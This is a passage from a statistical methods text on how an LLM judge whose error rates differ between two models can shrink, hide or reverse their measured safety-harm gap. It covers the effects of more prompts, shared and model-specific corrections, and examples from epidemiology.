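| Below −(1 + J̄)D | Below −D | Reversed and magnified | Below −7.4 |

If J̄ stays fixed, a correct result becomes a tie when S falls by the size of the true gap, and a full-sized reversal when S falls by twice that amount. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a magnified reversal between two real models on biology questions.

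The gap can become too small to detect well before S reaches −3.4. With 1,000 responses per model and observed rates around 13%, an observed gap of less than about 3 points is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Shrinkage has already reduced the 4-point gap to 3.4, so an S of −0.5 is enough to bring it below that threshold.

Crayton's method of subtracting the judge's misses from its false alarms gives the same thresholds as counts. Model A has 40 more harmful responses per 1,000 than model B. The observed gap vanishes if false alarms minus misses is 40 higher for B than for A. It reverses if the difference is more than 40, and the reversed gap is larger than the true gap if the difference is more than 80.

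### Missed harm alone

If the judge raises no false alarms, each observed rate is Se × π, and B's is higher than A's when

Se_B / Se_A > π_A / π_B.

With true rates of 12% and 8%, A gives harmful responses 1.5 times as often as B, so the measured order flips once the judge's sensitivity on B is more than 1.5 times its sensitivity on A. If the judge catches 90% of B's harmful responses, the order flips when it catches fewer than 60% of A's, which could happen if it often mistakes A's opening warnings for refusals.

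| Sensitivity on A | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B | J̄ × D (points) | S (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 2.8 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| 25% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 2.3 | −6.5 | −4.2 |

With a sensitivity of 50% on A, the judge misses 60 of A's harmful responses and 8 of B's. It ranks the models in the wrong order even though it labels the other 1,932 of the 2,000 responses correctly, an accuracy of 96.6%, and every response it flags is truly harmful.

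Missed harm alone can flip the order only if sensitivity on A is below π_B/π_A, which is 66.7% here, because sensitivity on B cannot exceed 100%. If A's true harm rate were twice B's, the limit would be 50%. If the true rates were 8.4% for A and 8% for B, the limit would be about 95%, so a judge that caught all of B's harmful responses would make the two models look roughly equal if it missed just one in twenty of A's.

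Missed harm alone is less able to produce a magnified reversal, where the observed gap has the wrong sign and is larger than the true gap. The lowest possible observed gap is −π_B, which occurs when the judge catches all of B's harm and none of A's. Missed harm alone can therefore magnify a reversal only if the true gap is smaller than B's harm rate, meaning that A's harm rate is less than twice B's.

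A smaller difference in sensitivity is enough if the judge also raises false alarms at the same rate on both models. The condition becomes J_B / J_A > π_A / π_B, where J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, and subtracting the same rate from both sensitivities increases the ratio between them. Suppose the jailbreak ensemble's sensitivity of 83.6% held for B and its false-positive rate of 37.9% held for both models. If the true rates were 12% for A and 8% for B, a sensitivity of 68.4% on A, about 15 points lower than on B, would hide the gap. Without false alarms, the sensitivity on A would have to be about 28 points lower than on B.

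The judge in the earlier fraud and violence example could also hide a gap this way. If all of A's harmful responses concerned fraud and all of B's concerned violence, the judge's sensitivity would be 60% for A and 90% for B, the values that produce a tie in the table.

### False alarms alone

When harm is rare, small differences in false-positive rates can make the safer model look worse. Suppose the true harm rates are 3% for A and 2% for B, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both. It flags 1% of A's harmless responses and 3% of B's, perhaps because B discusses dangerous subjects in more detail when it declines a request.

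| Per 10,000 responses | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 180 | 90 |
| False alarms | 97 | 294 | −197 |
| All flags | 367 | 474 | −107 |

The observed rates are 3.67% and 4.74%, a gap of −1.07 points. The true gap is 1 point, so this is a magnified reversal. The judge labels 97.8% of all responses correctly.

The tie comes much earlier, at a false-positive rate of about 1.9% on B. With equal sensitivity on both models, the difference in false-positive rates that hides a true gap is

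f_B − f_A = J_A × D / (1 − π_B).

In this example, the false-positive difference that hides the gap is 0.89 × 1 / 0.98, or about 0.9 points. When the judge is accurate and harm is rare, J_A and 1 − π_B are both close to 1, so a false-positive difference roughly the size of the true gap is enough to hide it. A sensitivity difference would have to be about 30 points to hide the same gap.

An evaluator would need people to label about 1,400 harmless responses from each model to put false-positive rates of 1% and 1.9% two standard errors apart. Labelling about 1,950 responses from each model would put the true harm rates two standard errors apart without a judge. At low harm rates, ruling out a hidden gap can therefore take nearly as much human labelling as measuring the gap directly.

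*Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies*, a veterinary study of diseases with a prevalence of 5% to 20%, stresses the importance of specificity above 95%. The judge in the example meets that standard for both models, with specificities of 99% and 97%, but still ranks them in the wrong order. To compare models, a judge's specificity needs to be similar for both as well as high.

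### Two small differences in the same direction

The two differences can together reverse the order even when neither is large enough to do so alone. A judge that flags B more readily in general will tend to catch more of B's harm and raise more false alarms on B, and both effects lower S. The next table returns to true harm rates of 12% and 8%.

| What differs between models | Sensitivity (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) | Observed rates (A, B) | Observed gap (points) |
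|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80%, 92% | 5%, 5% | 14.0%, 12.0% | 2.0 |
| False-positive rate | 90%, 90% | 4%, 7% | 14.3%, 13.6% | 0.7 |
| Both | 80%, 92% | 4%, 7% | 13.1%, 13.8% | −0.7 |

An evaluator who tested the two differences separately would find that the ranking stayed the same each time, and could wrongly conclude that it was reliable.

### When small sensitivity differences are enough

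Small differences in sensitivity can hide or reverse a true gap when the outcome the judge looks for is common. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines this problem for companies that use judges to compare a new version of an AI product with the current one. The judge labels good responses instead of harmful ones, so a positive gap means the new version is better.

In Schultzberg's worked example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the current version. Of the new version's responses, 65% are truly good, 2 points more than for the current version. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version, the observed gap is −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a slight decline. In the notation used here, J̄ × D is 1.67 points and S is −1.92.

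A 3-point difference in sensitivity is enough because nearly two-thirds of the responses are good, so S includes nearly two-thirds of that difference. A team that switched from comparing quality to comparing safety, where harm is usually rare, would have to watch the false-positive rate instead.

Schultzberg divides the gap as Li does, which leaves the condition for a reversal unchanged.

### Which gaps are at risk?

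Close comparisons are the easiest to reverse, as they are the easiest to inflate. For a negative S, the order reverses whenever

D < −S / J̄.

Suppose a judge has a J̄ of 0.85 and an S of −1.5 points at an average harm rate of 10%. It reverses all true gaps below about 1.8 points, and those below about 0.8 points also appear larger than they are. A true gap of 4 points keeps its direction but appears as 1.9 points. If J̄ were 0.40 with the same S, the judge would reverse every true gap below 3.75 points. A higher J̄ therefore reduces the range of true gaps that are reversed, although it also makes inflation easier.

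Large effects are much harder to reverse. In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the largest median bias multiplied the odds ratio by 1.38. The true odds ratio in that scenario was 0.1, so the estimate would be about 0.14, which still indicates a very strong protective effect. Safety differences between successive language models can be far smaller, so a bias of the same relative size could easily change which model appears safer.

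The largest difference in error rates limits when a reversal is possible. S is a weighted average of the sensitivity difference and the false-positive difference, so its magnitude cannot exceed that of the larger difference. If J̄ is positive and neither difference exceeds 3 points, an observed gap of more than 3 points must have the right sign, apart from sampling error. The sign of a smaller gap remains uncertain. Schultzberg proves a similar limit and applies it to the observed gap of −0.25 points. With error differences of up to 3 points, the true gap could lie between −3.8 and 3.2 points.

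The ratio rule from VanderWeele and Li provides another check. In the example where the judge reported 6.0% for A and 7.2% for B, B's observed rate was 1.2 times A's. If the two models are equally harmful, judge error can produce that ratio only if the sensitivity or the false-positive rate is at least 1.2 times as high on B as on A. If A is truly more harmful, the requirement is at least as strict, as long as J_B is positive. In the example, sensitivity was 1.8 times as high on B as on A. Meeting the requirement does not prove that the order is wrong, but if an audit can rule out ratios of 1.2 or more for both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, judge error cannot fully explain B's higher rate.

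### Why more prompts do not help

Adding prompts makes the observed gap more precise without bringing it closer to the true gap. The judge with sensitivities of 50% on A and 90% on B has expected harm rates of 6.0% and 7.2%, however many prompts the evaluator uses. The standard error of the gap, for n independent responses from each model, is

√[(0.060 × 0.940 + 0.072 × 0.928) / n].

With 500 responses per model, the standard error is 1.57 points, so the expected gap of −1.2 points has a z-score of about −0.8. Most evaluators would call that inconclusive. With 10,000 responses per model, the standard error falls to 0.35 points and the z-score is about −3.4, which looks like strong evidence that B is more harmful.

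| Responses per model | Standard error (points) | z-score of the expected gap | Chance that A appears more harmful | Chance of a significant result in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.57 | −0.8 | 22% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | −1.1 | 14% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | −3.4 | 0.03% | 93% |
| 24,000 | 0.23 | −5.3 | Almost zero | Over 99.9% |

The small study is more likely to rank the models correctly, but only because noise sometimes outweighs the judge's error. An evaluator with 10,000 responses would typically report a 95% interval from about −1.9 to −0.5 points, far from the true gap of 4. The calculation assumes independent samples, but two models that answer the same prompts often succeed and fail on the same ones. An analysis that uses this pairing usually has a smaller standard error, so the reversed gap would become statistically significant with fewer prompts.

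Schultzberg gives a similar example for product quality. With 1,000 tasks per version, a true improvement of 1.6 points and the same 3-point drop in sensitivity, the observed gap has the wrong sign 58% of the time. The expected gap is about −0.5 points, so larger samples make the wrong sign more likely. With independent samples, it would occur about 76% of the time with 10,000 tasks per version and 99% with 100,000.

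More prompts can also strengthen a false claim that two models are equally safe. If the judge detects 60% of one model's harmful responses and 90% of the other's, both observed rates are 7.2%. With 10,000 responses per model, the evaluator could typically report that the harm rates differ by no more than about 0.7 points, although the true difference is 4 points.

A much smaller sample with accurate labels would do better. If people correctly labelled 500 responses from each model, the expected gap would be the true 4 points, with a z-score of about 2.1. This study would rank the models correctly about 98% of the time, whereas the study with 10,000 judge labels per model would almost always rank them incorrectly.

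Epidemiologists make the same distinction between systematic and random error. The *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that a larger study reduces random error, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to attack success rates, the share of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. They argue that confidence intervals and hypothesis tests are not enough for a meaningful comparison because they account for sampling variation but not for systematic mismeasurement.

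Simulating random judge errors does not solve the problem either. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, reports 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The model rankings changed little, with an average Spearman correlation with the original ranking of 0.933 to 0.975 across the settings tested (1 means an identical order). The paper acknowledges that this result does not rule out systematic bias. If a simulation flips labels at the same rates for every model, S is zero by construction, so it can show how much noise the ranking withstands but cannot reproduce the kind of error that reverses the ranking.

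## Why can no direction of bias be assumed?

Without information about how the judge treats each model, the observed rates fit a world in which A is more harmful, one in which B is, and one in which they tie. The proof takes one model at a time. Choose any true harm rate π and any observed rate p, both strictly between 0 and 1, and a small positive number ε. Suppose the judge has

Se = p + (1 − π)ε and f = p − πε.

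The formula for the observed rate then gives

π × Se + (1 − π) × f = p + π(1 − π)ε − (1 − π)πε = p.

Youden's index for this judge is Se − f = ε, which is positive, so the judge is better than chance, yet the observed rate is still exactly p. Repeating the construction for the other model matches any pair of true rates to any pair of observed rates, whether or not the two pairs rank the models in the same order.

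ε does not have to be small, so the construction is not limited to judges barely better than chance, which few evaluators would use. It works for any J up to the smaller of p/π and (1 − p)/(1 − π), because these limits keep f at or above 0 and Se at or below 1. The baseline judge reported 15.2% for A and 11.8% for B when the true rates were 12% and 8%. The table shows two other ways to get the same observed rates, with J at 0.85 for both models throughout.

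| True rates (A, B) | Sensitivity (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) | Observed rates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, 8% | 90%, 90% | 5%, 5% | 15.2%, 11.8% |
| 10%, 10% | 91.7%, 88.3% | 6.7%, 3.3% | 15.2%, 11.8% |
| 8%, 12% | 93.4%, 86.6% | 8.4%, 1.6% | 15.2%, 11.8% |

In the last row, B is 4 points more harmful than A, but the judge's results show A as more harmful. The judge's error rates for the two models differ by less than 7 points.

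The limit on J also implies that, when harm is rare, a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate a model's harm rate but cannot greatly understate it. A judge with a J of 0.76 could turn a true rate of 8% into an observed rate of 30%, but only a judge with a J of 0.25 or less could turn a true rate of 12% into an observed rate of 3%.

Differential misclassification can bias a ratio towards or away from "no effect", depending on the proportions of people misclassified. This is a standard result in epidemiology, taught in ERIC Notebook (2015), a series from the University of North Carolina. *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, reaches the same conclusion for errors in recording outcomes. It adds that even equal error rates shrink an effect only on average, so a single study can still overstate it by chance.

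A plausible explanation of the judge's errors does not settle the direction of bias either, because there is often an equally plausible explanation for the opposite direction. In IARC's example of interviews about past exposures, people with cancer may remember their exposures more accurately than healthy people because they have thought about the causes of their illness, or report them less accurately because of stigma. Similarly, in an earlier example, Model A's long discussions of danger lowered S through missed harm and raised it through false alarms. A diagram of causes can help a researcher see whether error could depend on the exposure, but IARC notes that it shows neither the size nor the direction of the bias.

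### A judge that under-reports harm for every model

A judge that understates every model's harm does not necessarily understate the gap between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* argues that it must, in a comparison of two ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. Standard DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of safe and unsafe responses in random order, while the paper's method, Staged-Competence, introduces harder pairs gradually. The observed harm rate, averaged over three models and three benchmarks, was 23.5% for Standard DPO and 9.9% for Staged-Competence.

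To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, two of the authors labelled 200 responses without seeing which model or training method had produced them. The judge had called 100 unsafe and 100 safe. The human labels differed from the judge's on 14 responses. The judge had missed harm in 13 of them and wrongly called one safe response unsafe. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates for every method. It also concludes that, because Standard DPO produces more harm, the judge makes the gap look smaller, so the reported improvement of 13.6 points is, if anything, conservative.

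The conclusion about the gap needs an assumption that the audit did not test. Let u be the number of points by which the judge understates a model's harm rate, with A standing for Standard DPO and B for Staged-Competence. Then

D* = D − (u_A − u_B),

so the gap shrinks only if u_A is larger than u_B. Standard DPO has more harm to miss, and u_A would indeed be larger if the judge missed the same share of each method's harm. But the paper pools the 200 responses and gives no error rates for the separate methods.

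A different assumption fits the pooled audit and reverses the conclusion. Suppose the judge's labels are equally reliable for both methods, so that 99% of flagged responses and 13% of unflagged ones are truly harmful, as in the audit. The true rates would then be

- Standard DPO: 0.99 × 23.5% + 0.13 × 76.5% = 33.2%
- Staged-Competence: 0.99 × 9.9% + 0.13 × 90.1% = 21.5%

The judge would under-report harm for both methods, as the paper says, but the true improvement would be 11.7 points, less than the reported 13.6. The judge's sensitivity would be about 70% on Standard DPO and 46% on Staged-Competence.

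Counting the 13 misses by training method would help to choose between these assumptions. The audit also covered the models before any safety training, when the judge flagged about 85% of their responses. If the 100 unflagged responses came in equal numbers from the three groups, about 12 of the 13 misses would be from the models without safety training under equal sensitivity, but only four or five under equally reliable labels.

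Sensitivity may also have been unequal because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, had filtered the training data too. It kept only pairs in which it had labelled the preferred response safe and the rejected one unsafe. A method that learns those labels more thoroughly may mostly remove the kinds of harm that GPT-4o-mini recognises, leaving harm that the same judge is less likely to catch.

None of this casts much doubt on which method is safer. If the judge raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Standard DPO's harm, it would have to catch less than 38% of Staged-Competence's harm for the reported order to be wrong. But the reported improvement would be too large if the judge caught less than 79% of Staged-Competence's harm.

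### Equal accuracy and equal J

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still reverse their safety ranking, because misses and false alarms lower accuracy equally but shift the measured harm rate in opposite directions. Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 responses, of which 120 of A's and 80 of B's are harmful, and the judge makes 50 mistakes on each model. On A, all 50 are misses, so it flags 70 responses. On B, all 50 are false alarms, so it flags 130. The judge is 95% accurate on both models, but it reports harm rates of 7% for A and 13% for B, when the true rates are 12% and 8%.

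The judge's accuracy limits how far its mistakes can move the observed gap between two models. Each mistake changes the number of flags by one, so 50 mistakes in 1,000 responses can move an observed rate by at most 5 points. If accuracy is at least a on both models, the observed gap lies within 2(1 − a) of the true gap. A judge that is more than 98% accurate on both models therefore cannot reverse a true gap of 4 points. Accuracy has to be measured on the responses being compared, or a random sample of them, because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless responses.

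A judge with the same J on both models can create a false gap, as an earlier example showed, or reverse a true one. A reversal is possible, for example, if the judge's sensitivity is 75% on A and 95% on B, and its false-positive rate is 5% on A and 25% on B.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 95% | −20 points |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 25% | −20 points |
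| J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| True harm rate | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| Observed harm rate | 13.4% | 30.6% | −17.2 points |

S is −20 points at every harm rate, but accuracy on an audit sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses would not reveal this. Accuracy on such a sample is (1 + J)/2, which is 85% for both models.

When J is the same on both models, sensitivity and the false-positive rate must differ between the models by the same amount, which is at most 1 − J. The observed gap therefore lies between J × D − (1 − J) and J × D + (1 − J), where D is the true gap. Without further information, the observed order is guaranteed to match the true order only if the true gap is larger than (1 − J)/J. That threshold is about 43 percentage points when J is 0.70 and about 18 when J is 0.85. For a true gap of 4 points, J would have to exceed about 0.96 on both models to guarantee the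 correct order.

### A direction measured on other prompts

An evaluator might measure the direction of a judge's bias on one prompt set and expect the same direction on another. That can fail even if the judge's error rates do not change, as it would for the earlier judge whose errors cancelled only at an average harm rate of 10%. Suppose sensitivity is 90% on A and 70% on B, and the false-positive rate is 3% on A and 8% on B. The differences are +20 and −5 points, so

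S = 0.20 × π̄ − 0.05 × (1 − π̄) = 0.25 × π̄ − 0.05.

This is zero at an average harm rate of 20%, negative below it and positive above it. The next table keeps the true gap at 4 points and changes only the average harm rate.

| True rates (A, B) | Average harm rate | J̄ × D (points) | S (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, 3% | 5% | 2.98 | −3.75 | −0.77 |
| 12%, 8% | 10% | 2.98 | −2.50 | 0.48 |
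| 22%, 18% | 20% | 2.98 | 0 | 2.98 |
| 32%, 28% | 30% | 2.98 | 2.50 | 5.48 |

Depending on the prompts, the same judge can reverse the gap, nearly hide it, shrink it or inflate it. The judge misses fewer of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags fewer of its harmless ones, and these two differences shift the measured gap in opposite directions. Whenever the shifts are opposed, S changes sign at the average harm rate equal to the size of the false-positive difference divided by the combined size of the false-positive and miss-rate differences. Here that rate is 5/25, or 20%.

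Real prompt sets can easily fall on both sides of such a point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports observed harm rates for the model Yi-1.5-9B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, of 2.1% after Standard DPO and 0.3% after Staged-Competence. When an attack forced the model to begin with the opening of a harmful response, the rates were 34.2% and 15.3%. The two methods average about 1% on AdvBench and 25% under the attack. If those were the true rates and the judge in the table assessed the responses, with Standard DPO as A, S would be −4.7 points on AdvBench and +1.2 under the attack. The judge would report Standard DPO as safer on AdvBench and more harmful under the attack.

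Assuming fixed error rates also favours the evaluator, because the rates can change with the material. The Interphone study of mobile phones and brain tumours, which IARC describes, compared people's reports of their phone use with network operators' records. People with tumours and healthy controls misreported by similar amounts overall, and both groups reported too few calls. But for periods further in the past, reports became less accurate among people with tumours and not among controls. Few participants had the relevant records, so this finding is provisional. A check on recent phone use alone would have suggested equal error and missed the possible difference.

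### Two examples from epidemiology

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulates studies in which the bias changes direction when two error rates are swapped. Each simulated study had 10,000 people, 70% of them vaccinated, and 20% of the unvaccinated had the disease. The studies estimated the odds ratio, the odds of disease among vaccinated people divided by the odds among the unvaccinated. A lower ratio means a more effective vaccine. The bias is the estimated odds ratio divided by the true one.

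| Sensitivity (vaccinated, unvaccinated) | Specificity | Median bias | Vaccine appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5%, 92.5% | 100% | 1.09 | Less effective than it is |
| 92.5%, 97.5% | 100% | 0.96 | More effective than it is |
| 92.5%, 97.5% | 99% | 1.08 (true odds ratio 0.2) | Less effective than it is |

When specificity is perfect, the direction of bias depends on which group has the higher sensitivity. In the last row, a 1% false-positive rate in both groups outweighs the difference in sensitivity and biases the estimate towards no effect, as it did in every scenario with that rate.

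The direction of bias also depends on which measure the researcher reports. If the true odds ratio is 0.1, then 2.4% of the vaccinated have the disease and the true difference is 17.6 percentage points. With perfect specificity, the expected observed difference is 16.1 points under one pattern of sensitivity and 17.2 under the other. Both differences are too small, but the observed odds ratio is too high under the first pattern and too low under the second.

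The simulation treats unequal sensitivity as a possibility. The paper cites a Danish registry study that found no evidence that sensitivity differed between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, though few of the vaccinated people in the study had tested positive. Safety evaluators have a similar problem because the safer model produces fewer harmful responses, so the judge's sensitivity is harder to measure on that model.

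A historical case shows how much a conclusion can depend on whether error rates are equal. In 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis introduced handwashing with chlorine at a Vienna maternity clinic to prevent puerperal sepsis, an infection after childbirth. He compared deaths from all causes before and after the change. This measure captured every death from sepsis, a sensitivity of 100%, but it also produced some false positives by counting women who died of other causes.

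Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, reanalysed his figures, in which deaths fell by 8.0 percentage points, from about 10% of admitted women to 2.0%. The reanalysis varied the specificity in each period between 70% and 100% and kept the combinations that implied a positive number of sepsis deaths. The corrected change ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0 point. The result changed markedly only when specificity differed between the two periods.

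The two extremes follow from the formula for p. With a sensitivity of 100%, the true rate is (p − f)/(1 − f). If f was 9% before handwashing and zero afterwards, sepsis deaths rose from about 1% of women to 2%, so handwashing would appear slightly harmful. If f was zero before and 1% afterwards, sepsis deaths fell from about 10% to 1%.

Stang and colleagues found no evidence that specificity had changed over time, and one of Semmelweis's figures makes the harmful scenario hard to believe. His reports imply that sepsis caused 92% of deaths in two of the early years, 1840 to 1842. If the same share held throughout the early period, other causes killed fewer than 1% of the women, f was about 1% instead of 9%, and sepsis deaths fell from about 9% to at most 2%. Here an outside figure for one of the two groups is enough to establish the direction of the effect, because the later rate is low whatever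 its specificity.

### Conditions that restore a direction

One useful condition is that the judge flags A at least as readily as B among harmful responses and also among harmless ones, meaning that Se_A ≥ Se_B and f_A ≥ f_B. Both parts of S are then zero or positive at every harm rate, so S cannot be negative. If A is truly more harmful and J̄ is positive,

D* = J̄ × D + S ≥ J̄ × D > 0,

and the judge cannot reverse the order, although it may inflate the gap.

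An evaluator can also use the condition to decide which observed results to trust. If B's observed rate is higher even though the judge is at least as ready to flag A, B must be the more harmful model, apart from sampling error. A higher observed rate for A does not show which model is more harmful, because S alone could have produced it. In the last row of the first table in this section, for example, the judge flagged A more readily in both classes and reported a higher rate for A, although A was the safer model.

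The evaluator has to check the judge on both harmful and harmless responses. The judge that changed direction between prompt sets was more likely to flag A's harmful responses and less likely to flag its harmless ones, and on the mildest prompts it reversed the models' safety ranking.

An evaluator who does not know which model the judge favours can use limits on the error rates instead. Suppose that sensitivity is at least s and the false-positive rate is at most φ for both models. A's observed rate is lowest when the judge catches only a share s of A's harm and raises no false alarms on A, so p_A is at least s × π_A. B's is highest when the judge catches all of B's harm and flags a share φ of B's harmless responses, so p_B is at most π_B + φ(1 − π_B). The order is therefore safe when

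s × π_A > π_B + φ(1 − π_B).

For true rates of 12% and 8% and an s of 0.90, the left-hand side is 10.8%. If φ is 0.02, the right-hand side is 8% + 0.02 × 92% = 9.84%, so no judge within these limits can reverse the order. If φ is 0.04, the right-hand side is 11.68%, so a judge within the limits could report 10.8% for A and 11.7% for B. A reversal becomes possible once φ reaches about 3%.

The next table gives the true harm rate that A must exceed for the order to be safe, with s at 0.90.

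| True harm rate of B | A must exceed, if φ = 0.02 | A must exceed, if φ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 8% | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| 30% | 34.9% | 36.4% |

Even if the false-positive rate is at most 2%, A has to be more than three times as harmful as B for the guarantee to hold when B's harm rate is 1%. A high false-positive rate leaves almost no guarantee. If the jailbreak ensemble's average error rates (s = 0.836, φ = 0.379) were the limits for each model and B's true harm rate were 8%, A's would have to exceed 51%.

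Evaluators do not know the true rates, but they can apply the same limits to the observed rates. A's true rate is at least (p_A − φ)/(1 − φ), and B's is at most p_B/s. If A's lowest possible rate is above B's highest, A is more harmful. With observed rates of 13% and 9%, an s of 0.90 and a φ of 0.02, A's true rate is at least 11.2% and B's is at most 10%, so the order is certain apart from sampling error. With a φ of 0.04, A's true rate could be as low as 9.4%, below B's maximum of 10%, so the order is uncertain.

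The limits have to come from responses from both models that people have labelled. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's false-positive rate on one model is below 2%, people would need to label at least 149 randomly chosen harmless responses from that model, and the judge would have to flag none of them. Showing that its sensitivity is above 90% would take at least 29 randomly chosen harmful responses, and the judge would have to catch them all. A single mistake by the judge in either group raises the number required.

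## Does a shared correction or a reference model remove the error?

Neither a shared correction nor a reference model can fix a reversed ranking of two models. Both methods adjust the two observed rates in the same way, while the reversal comes from judge errors that differ between the models. Correcting each model's rate with the judge's error rates for that model does restore the right order, but it requires human labels for every model.

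An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can solve p = f + Jπ for the true harm rate:

π̂ = (p − f) / J,

where the hat marks an estimate. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the baseline judge, with f at 5% and J at 0.85, it turns an observed 15.2% back into (15.2 − 5)/0.85 = 12%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator partly because one set of human labels can serve many evaluations. They assume that the judge's label depends only on the true label, and in the same way for the human-labelled responses as for the responses under test. If so, the share of harmful responses can differ between the two sets without biasing the estimate. They defend this assumption by pointing out that evaluators use the same judge and instructions for both sets, but warn that response length, style or prompt type could violate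 it.

Lee and colleagues state the condition for datasets, not for models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that evaluators may be tempted by it to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model they compare. A new model would then need no human labels. But two models' responses can easily differ in length and style, the factors that Lee and colleagues warn about.

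### A shared correction keeps the observed order

If the evaluator corrects both models with the same f and J, the corrected gap is

(p_A − f)/J − (p_B − f)/J = (p_A − p_B)/J = D*/J.

When both models get the same correction, the false-positive rate cancels in the gap between them. Dividing by J, when J is between 0 and 1, enlarges the gap without changing its sign, so a reversed gap stays reversed.

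In the earlier reversed example, the judge caught 50% of A's harmful responses and 90% of B's, raised no false alarms, and reported harmful-response rates of 6.0% for A and 7.2% for B. With 1,000 responses from each model, it caught 132 of the 200 harmful ones, a pooled sensitivity of 0.66. Dividing both reported rates by 0.66 gives 9.1% for A and 10.9% for B. This correction changes the gap (A minus B) from −1.2 to −1.8 points, while the true gap is +4 points.

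The two corrected rates average 10%, which matches the true average because the pooled error rates describe the judge's behaviour on the two models together. An evaluator who compared the corrected results with the overall share of harmful responses in the human-labelled sample would find good agreement but still rank the models in the wrong order.

More generally, suppose the shared J equals J̄, the average for the two models. Dividing D* = J̄ × D + S by J̄ gives

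D*/J̄ = D + S/J̄.

The correction removes the shrinkage completely but magnifies the error-difference term. The table shows the effect in percentage points for a true gap of 4 points and a J̄ of 0.85.

| S | Raw gap | Corrected gap | Distance from truth, raw | Distance from truth, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
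| −3.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| −5.0 | −1.6 | −1.9 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

A shared correction works perfectly when S is zero and helps a little when the judge has shrunk the gap without reversing it. It increases the error when the judge has inflated or reversed the gap. An evaluator who sees only the judge's labels cannot tell which of these cases applies.

The estimator can also give a negative harm rate when a model's observed rate is below f. Evaluators usually replace negative estimates with zero. This clipping can turn a reversed gap into a tie, but it cannot restore the correct order because it never raises the lower estimate above the higher one.

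### One model's error rates for both

A shared correction often begins with a developer who has human labels for the current model and none for its successor. Suppose the developer uses B's error rates to correct A. The estimate for A is (p_A − f_B)/J_B, and substituting p_A = f_A + J_A π_A shows that it misses the true rate by

[π_A (Se_A − Se_B) + (1 − π_A)(f_A − f_B)] / J_B.

*Bias and Uncertainty* derives the same expression for accuracy. The expression closely resembles S, but its weights come from A's own harm rate, and dividing by J_B makes it larger. B's estimate is unbiased, so the gap has the same bias as A's estimate. When harm is rare, most of that bias comes from false positives. If J_B is 0.85 and A's true harm rate is 12%, a false-positive rate two points higher on A than on B adds about 2.1 points to A's corrected rate.

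In the reversed example, the judge's only error is missing harm, and the bias is 0.12 × (−40)/0.9 = −5.3 points. The next table compares the choices of error rates.

| Error rates used | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw rates) | 6.0% | 7.2% | −1.2 |
| B's for both | 6.7% | 8.0% | −1.3 |
| Pooled for both | 9.1% | 10.9% | −1.8 |
| A's for both | 12.0% | 14.4% | −2.4 |
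| Each model's own | 12.0% | 8.0% | +4.0 |

Only model-specific correction ranks the models correctly. A shared correction based on A's error rates estimates A's harm exactly but gives the least accurate estimate of the gap between the models.

*Bias and Uncertainty* reports a simulation of two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. The judge's J was 0.3 on the first model. As J on the second model rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the shared correction became steadily more biased. At 0.6, the corrected gap was further from the true gap than the raw gap was, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap less often.

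### What model-specific correction costs

Model-specific correction needs a separate set of human labels for each model, including each new release. Sharing error rates across models avoids this extra labelling only if the evaluator already knows that the rates are similar, and checking that takes labels for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty* therefore considers part of the saving impossible to achieve, although later evaluations of the same judge and models could share error rates once an evaluator had shown them to be stable.

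The second cost is variance. In the notation used here, the approximation that Lee and colleagues give for one model is

Var(π̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²,

where n is the number of responses with judge labels only, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled harmless and harmful responses. Running the judge on more responses reduces only the first term. The other two reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and dividing by J² enlarges all three. For a model-specific comparison, the evaluator adds the variances for the two models. Under a shared correction, f cancels and only the uncertainty in J remains, weighted by the square of the observed gap, so a small gap looks very precise.

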